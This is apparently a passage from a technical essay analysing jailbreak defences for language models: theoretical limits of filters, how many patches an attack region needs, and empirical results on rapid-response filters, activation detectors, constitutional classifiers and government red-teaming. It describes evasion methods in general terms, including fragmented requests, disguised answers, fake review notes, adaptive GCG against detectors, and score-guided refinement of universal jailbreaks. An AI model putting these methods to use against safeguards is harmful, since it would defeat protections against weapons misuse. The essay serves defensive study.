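The simplest wrapper changed nothing. The theorem correctly predicted that 66 cells would stay unsafe, but this match is automatic, because when $\ell$ is zero the formula just lists the cells that were unsafe to begin with. The matches in two smaller runs, with seven unsafe cells each, are automatic for the same reason.

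Other wrappers could move a cell a limited number of steps across the grid towards lower scores.

| Maximum steps | Cells still unsafe (of 66) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55 |
| 2 | 47 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 |

These wrappers jump, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, and those with enough reach removed every unsafe cell. The result is less impressive because moving a prompt eight cells may turn it into a quite different request, but it still shows that a jumping defence can be complete on this map.

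Only one test had an outcome that was not settled in advance. Bhatt and colleagues fitted a smooth surface to the map and built a wrapper that moves cells almost sideways, at 89.5 degrees to the downhill direction. This keeps $\ell$ low, at 0.86, and makes the theorem's condition hold. The theorem predicted that three particular cells would stay unsafe, and all three did, but so did 65 others. Also, no developer would choose a wrapper that moves prompts along lines of nearly constant harm.

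We can learn little about the basic theorem from the run either. The theorem guarantees an input with a score of exactly 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues class ten cells as boundary cells, but the closest was 0.375 away from that score. They expect the gap to vanish on a finer grid but haven't shown this. The steepest rate of change on the map was 23.63, close to 25, the maximum possible between neighbouring cells when scores run from 0 to 1. At this resolution, a steep but continuous score would look the same as one that jumps.

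### Limits that do not depend on continuity

This theorem does not cover filters that refuse prompts, but those filters have other limits. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under cryptographic assumptions and for some language models, no filter can reliably screen out harmful prompts if it runs much faster than the model, and they find similar barriers for filters that rewrite prompts. They designed those models for the proof and acknowledge that the models' behaviour may be contrived.

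Amer and colleagues identify a computational limit on filters that read the model's answers. For a model that can produce any finite text, a filter that blocks every forbidden answer and passes every permitted one exists if and only if some program can always decide correctly whether an answer is forbidden. Such a program is easy to write for a list of banned phrases, but none exists for a ban on all code that would do something harmful when run, because no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do.

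Real chatbots limit the length of their answers, and for any fixed limit a perfect filter exists in principle, even if it is only an immense list of forbidden answers. Amer and colleagues also stress that their theorem sets no minimum error rate for a filter in ordinary use. When the harm lies in an action, a monitor can watch the program run and stop it just before the forbidden step, so it doesn't have to predict what the program will do. This works only if the developer can list the harmful actions and the monitor can see and stop every one.

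None of these theorems measures how hard it is to find the prompts that still get through. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, describes raising that difficulty as the goal in its account of a paper by Apostol Vassilev on the limits of AI security. Developers would keep searching for weaknesses until finding a new exploit takes more resources than attackers have.

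## What patches and broader training achieve

The work needed to make new jailbreaks hard to find depends mainly on how far each patch reaches and how many independent directions the attack region extends in.

### How many patches a region needs

Suppose the attack region is a ball of radius $R$ in $k$ dimensions, and each patch blocks everything within a distance $r$ of one known attack. If $V_k$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1, the region has volume $V_k R^k$ and a patch removes at most $V_k r^k$. The number of patches $N$ therefore satisfies

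$$N \ge \frac{V_k R^k}{V_k r^k} = \left(\frac{R}{r}\right)^k$$

The real number is higher, because round patches have to overlap to leave no gaps.

| Dimension $k$ | $R/r = 2$ | $R/r = 5$ | $R/r = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 25 | 100 |
| 5 | 32 | 3,125 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 9.8 million | 10 billion |

Doubling the reach of a patch divides the minimum number of patches by four when $k = 2$ and by 1,024 when $k = 10$. Here $k$ is the dimension of the attack region, not of the space around it. A region that is long in two directions and much thinner than a patch in thousands of others needs about as many patches as a flat disc. The connectivity experiments don't determine $k$, because a path shows only one direction of free movement.

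The formula doesn't depend on whether the region is connected. A disc of radius $10r$ needs at least 100 patches. Four separate discs of radius $5r$ have the same total area and need at least 25 each, or 100 in total. If the pieces are smaller than a patch, scattering them can increase the number of patches needed. 400 discs of radius $r/2$ have the same total area, but if they lie far apart, each needs its own patch, for a total of 400.

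If a blocked attack belongs to a connected region larger than the patch, an attacker can change it step by step until it works again. The first few changes fail, so the attacker needs something other than success to guide them, such as an unpatched copy of the model or a score that shows how close a prompt came to passing. If the blocked attack was isolated, the attacker has to start a new search.

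A developer can follow the same path to collect training data. *Jailbreak Connectivity* tested 21 images on its curve, and all of them were working attacks that could serve as training examples. Covering a path of length $\ell$ takes only about $\ell/2r$ patches, though the region around the path may extend in other directions.

Real patches rarely block a ball-shaped region. A retrained classifier can block everything on one side of a boundary, and if all attacks lie on that side, one such patch stops them all, however many dimensions the space has. But a patch that covers too large a region also blocks harmless prompts, so it is useful to measure both how many new attacks a patch stops and how many harmless prompts it blocks.

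### What one example can block

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, measured this for six attack strategies. (They are a different team from the one behind *Navigating the Safety Landscape*.) The strategies include PAIR, requests written in cipher, and Crescendo, which steers a conversation towards a forbidden topic over several turns. The best of their five methods works as follows:

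1. Take one successful jailbreak from each strategy.
2. Have a language model imitate it for other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per strategy.
3. Train a filter on these imitations and on harmless prompts. The filter checks each prompt before the chatbot answers.
4. Test the filter on new prompts that use the same strategies, and on variants it has not seen. For ciphers, the variant switches to Morse code.

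Across three chatbots, the updated filter reduced the success rate by 99.6% for the original strategies and by 93.6% for slightly changed variants. The share of the success rate that remained was therefore about sixteen times as large for the variants (6.4% against 0.4%). A filter built from text patterns also did well on the original strategies but lost much more of its effectiveness on the variants.

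The patch generalised mostly because of the imitations. When Peng and colleagues trained the filter on repeated copies of the single example instead, attacks of both kinds succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of imitations.

The filter wrongly refused few additional requests. Peng and colleagues set its threshold to keep the refusal rate close to the original system's. They note that this result may be partly due to training the filter on harmless prompts from the same collection they used to test it.

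The weakness shrank considerably around the six known strategies. It is less clear whether it moved elsewhere, because the test used prepared sets of prompts rather than an attacker who could experiment with the updated filter. Every variant also belonged to a strategy the filter had been trained on. Probes trained on some attack methods often misclassify others, so a seventh strategy might succeed much more often than the variants did. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the filter learns may design attacks around it.

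The method also works only after at least one attack has succeeded, so it suits cases where a single harmful answer does little damage and the developer notices attacks quickly.

### Training against attacks that nobody has reported

Developers can try to anticipate attacks rather than wait for them. Many jailbreaks reuse the same parts, such as a persona, an encoding or a demand for a certain answer format. With 30 such parts, an attacker can make 4,060 different combinations of three. A developer could cover all of these combinations by training the model to resist each of the 30 parts separately, provided that the resistance still held when the parts appeared together.

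*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives some indirect evidence of what patches and broader training achieve. Its toolkit broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, recombined them automatically and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain, and $24 for one that worked for cyberattacks. FAR.AI reports that every weakness it found belongs to a known class for which defences already exist.

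Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all the recombined attacks, so their safeguards evidently cover many combinations of known parts, though the universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol shows that its safeguards don't cover everything. The test measured each system as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the resistance came from training and how much from filters. It also assumed an attacker with little expertise. For some models, the leaderboard's testers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks when they applied expert knowledge.

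Developers can also train a model to resist jailbreaks without using jailbreak prompts. They shift the model's embeddings or activations in a direction that makes a harmful answer more likely, and teach it to refuse anyway. One such shift removes the refusal signal, which many jailbreaks weaken. A single shift can represent every prompt that produces the same internal state, however different the prompts look, so each training example may cover far more attacks than a written prompt would.

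*Steering Beyond the Support* describes a defence that simulates jailbroken activations without using any known attack strategy. It argues that existing methods for steering activations fail on unseen attacks because they learn from a fixed set of jailbreaks. Simulation doesn't depend on such a set, but it only helps if the simulated activations cover the ones that real jailbreak prompts cause.

Two earlier defences of this general kind often failed against a trained attacker. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* first gives an attacking model ideas from a large collection of research papers on jailbreaks, then trains it and a defending model against each other in rounds. After its first round of training, the attacker succeeded 73% of the time against representation rerouting, which trains a model to divert its internal states from harmful content. The same attacks succeeded 57%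 of the time against latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave safely under harmful shifts in its activations.

These rates show that neither defence eliminated the weakness, but we would need the undefended models' rates to tell how much each defence reduced it. The later rounds are meant to deal with attacks that change. In each round, the attacker looks for new strategies, and the defender trains on those the attacker finds.

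### What hardened weights have in common

Adversarial training of image classifiers follows the same principle. The developer generates attack images throughout training and teaches the network to label them correctly. In 2020, Zhao and colleagues attacked nine networks along the path between an ordinary classifier and a hardened one, changing pixels by up to 8 grey levels out of 255, and found a barrier in the loss on the attack images.

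They found a similar barrier between two hardened networks, where the networks along the path were easier to attack than either endpoint. But they had trained these paths only to keep the ordinary loss low. When they trained the path adversarially, it stayed robust between the two hardened networks. So hardened networks aren't necessarily isolated from each other, but a path chosen for ordinary performance may leave the hardened region.

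If language models behave in the same way, a developer who keeps training a hardened model could undo some of its protection without noticing, because the model's scores on ordinary tasks would stay the same. To catch this, the developer would have to repeat the attacks after every update, including updates unrelated to safety.

Zhao and colleagues also used such paths to repair backdoored networks, which give a label the attacker has chosen when an image contains a hidden pattern. They trained a path between two of these networks on clean images. With 2,500 images, one network near the start of the path classified 88% of ordinary images correctly, and the pattern worked only 1.1% of the time, compared with nearly 100% before. With only 50 images, the pattern still worked just 2.5% of the time, but accuracy fell to 63%.

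By this measure, the repair almost removed the weakness. It still worked when Zhao and colleagues simulated an attacker who had prepared for it. Jailbreaks may be harder to remove than backdoors because they often exploit abilities that the developer wants to keep, such as role-play and decoding, whereas a backdoor serves no purpose for ordinary users.

### Following a prompt through the layers

A defence can also leave the weights alone and watch how the model processes each prompt. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, follow a prompt's activations from layer to layer. (They are not the team that joined two jailbreak images.) Their trajectory is the route of a single prompt through the model, not a path between two attacks. The detector works in three steps:

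1. Store the activations of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts at every layer.
2. For a new prompt, rank the stored prompts by distance at each layer, and record the average rank of the ten nearest harmless ones.
3. Flag the prompt if its sequence of ranks looks unusual for a harmless prompt.

Harmless prompts stay close to other harmless prompts in every layer. Jailbreaks tend to start near harmful prompts and move towards harmless ones in later layers, so a detector that uses only a late layer may miss them. Building the detector requires no jailbreaks, so it isn't tied to particular known attacks.

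On Llama 2 7B, the detector caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. It flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about a bomb-shaped cake. Across ten types of attack, it had a 0.94 probability of rating a random jailbreak as more suspicious than a random harmless prompt, compared with 0.65 for Gradient Cuff, 0.56 for SmoothLLM and 0.5 for guessing.

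Attacks adapted to a particular defence have repeatedly broken published defences, including the twelve in *The Attacker Moves Second* and four activation-based detectors that Zhang and colleagues attacked. Zhang and colleagues tested their own detector by adding a second goal to GCG that rewarded suffixes for making the activations look harmless. They tried three versions of this goal, each at nine strengths, and the detector still flagged 85% of the attacks on average.

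That average overstates how well the detector works. In six of the 27 settings, GCG never got the model to comply, and the detector flagged every one of those failed attacks. The share of attempts that both jailbroke the model and escaped detection is more informative. It was below 8% on average but 19% at the attacker's best setting. If each attempt had an independent 19% chance of success, an attacker would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

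The weakness therefore shrank but did not disappear. The ranks also change in jumps, so GCG could not search against the detector directly and had to use substitutes. A search better suited to ranks might find more attacks.

*TERM* intervenes while the model is writing its answer. It compares how widely the model spreads its attention during the answer with the spread over the prompt. If the spread stays higher than expected, the method weakens or reverses one layer's contribution. Against seven types of attack, it stopped an average of 97% of attempts on one of its three main models and 98% on another.

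The method doesn't need a fixed description of a jailbreak's internal state, which helps if attack families occupy different parts of activation space. But harmless answers can also raise the signal, as the paper acknowledges, and an attacker might look for prompts that keep it low.

### Borrowing a defence from a similar model

Developers often run many models, and testing a patch on each is expensive. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) examined whether a defence chosen for one model also protects another. They compared 82 models from 24 providers by asking them the same questions and converting the answers into embeddings. Two models are close if the average embeddings of their answers to each question are close. This distance doesn't measure how close two prompts are.

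The defence was a single example of a harmful request and a refusal, placed before each user's prompt. For each of 23 models, Helm and colleagues tried 220 such examples and kept the one that blocked the most attacks. They then tested the chosen examples on other models, using 550 attacks.

The defence worked better with an example from the most similar model than with one from a model by the same provider, but this advantage nearly disappeared when a language model judged the answers. On 30 models where both comparisons were possible, the most similar model's example reduced the attack success rate by 32.7 percentage points and the same provider's by 28.6, counting any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. With a language model as judge, the reductions were 22.1 and 21.2 points. Examples from three well-chosen models gave at least 93% of the benefit of using all 23.

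However, the models also refused many more harmless requests. When each of the 23 models used its own best example, the share of harmless requests answered fell from 73% to 41% as measured by counting refusal phrases, and from 68% to 47% as scored by the judge. In a check on 11 models with new attacks, harmful and harmless answers fell by almost the same amount. The attack region shrank mainly because the models refused more of everything. It is unknown whether a more selective defence would transfer as well.

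### Classifiers that look for harmful content

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers target the content an attack is meant to produce. They are language models trained on artificial examples, which another model generates from a "constitution" of plain-language rules about what is allowed. The original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier to check prompts and another to check the answer as the chatbot wrote it.

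If the answer classifier detects a harmful answer, it blocks that answer whichever prompt produced it, so the shape of the attack region doesn't matter. The theorem about continuous wrappers doesn't apply, because the classifier can withhold an answer.

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the original system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also added 23.7% to computing costs and raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Participants in a public bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

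*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two types of attack that still worked in further testing. One scatters a harmful request in harmless-looking fragments across a longer prompt. The other gets the chatbot to disguise its answer, sometimes so well that it makes sense only to someone who has read the prompt. A classifier that reads only one side of the conversation can miss both.

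Such attacks also make the chatbot less capable. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that combine fragments with disguised answers. The difference between the two attacks suggests that an attacker could find a version that reduces capability less.

Cunningham and colleagues responded by changing the design instead of blocking these particular attacks. They introduced an "exchange" classifier, which checks the prompt and answer together. To save compute, they then added a first stage that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the larger classifier. In the final system, the first stage is a probe on the chatbot's activations.

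Paid testers tried to get each system to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack is a high-risk vulnerability if it gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight. An answer is sufficiently detailed if it scores at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost (original = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
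|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The rate fell by almost three quarters from the first system to the last, but the counts are small. At the original rate, the last system's 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities, and one or none would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The two-stage system gives stronger evidence of an improvement. It had five vulnerabilities where the original rate predicts between ten and eleven, and five or fewer would occur by chance about 5% of the time. These estimates treat attempts as independent, but testers build on what they learn. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and payments changed partway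 through.

Four of the attacks on the original design got the model to answer all eight questions, and testers took an average of 27 hours to find them. In the bounty programme, testers found one such attack on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none on the other two systems. But Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and considerable effort. In that system, at least, the weakness was harder to find but still present.

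The probe helps because its mistakes differ from those of the larger classifier. If two detectors each miss 5% of attacks, only 0.25% get past both when their misses are independent, but 5% do when they miss the same attacks. In tests on stored attacks, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the classifier's than the scores of two separate classifiers did with each other. The probe also needs very little extra computing, because the chatbot has already computed the activations. The researchers estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about a twenty-thousandth as much computing per token as a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

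Anthropic estimates that the final system uses about 1% more computation. It also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05% of traffic. The version of the original design in the table already refused only 0.073%, so most of that drop doesn't come from the new design. Still, 0.05% is a hundredth of the false-alarm rate at which Zhang and colleagues tested their detector.

### Attacks found, fixed and found again

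Government testers have repeatedly examined several of these systems. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In one case, the testers got past early classifiers with false notes, such as a claim that a human had already reviewed the material, and Anthropic patched this weakness.

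In another case, testers found a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful conversations, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. The testers also found universal jailbreaks tailored to Anthropic's defences, which split harmful text into innocent-looking pieces. Anthropic doesn't give success rates before and after each fix, so we can't tell how broadly the patch or the redesign worked.

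OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes a similar cycle. From May to August 2025, AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. The testers submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product or how it enforced its rules, while others led it to train the classifiers further.

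By the end of testing, universal jailbreaks still existed, but finding one took sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers, but an ordinary attacker who tried variations of a blocked prompt would probably be banned before finding one that worked. Monitoring can therefore make a region of jailbreaks harder to search even if its size stays the same.

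The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that, for some types of malicious request, its experts needed 40 times as long to jailbreak one model as to jailbreak another released six months earlier. The comparison covers two whole systems, so the difference can't be credited to any one patch. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

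In the tests of Anthropic's classifiers, the government testers built an automated system that started from a weak jailbreak and refined it step by step into an effective universal one. Anthropic had given them direct access to the classifiers' scores, which can show whether a blocked prompt is getting closer to passing. Most attackers would see only a refusal. Anthropic says it is using the finished jailbreak to improve its safeguards. The intermediate versions would also be useful, because they would show the attack's route and whether each version worked.
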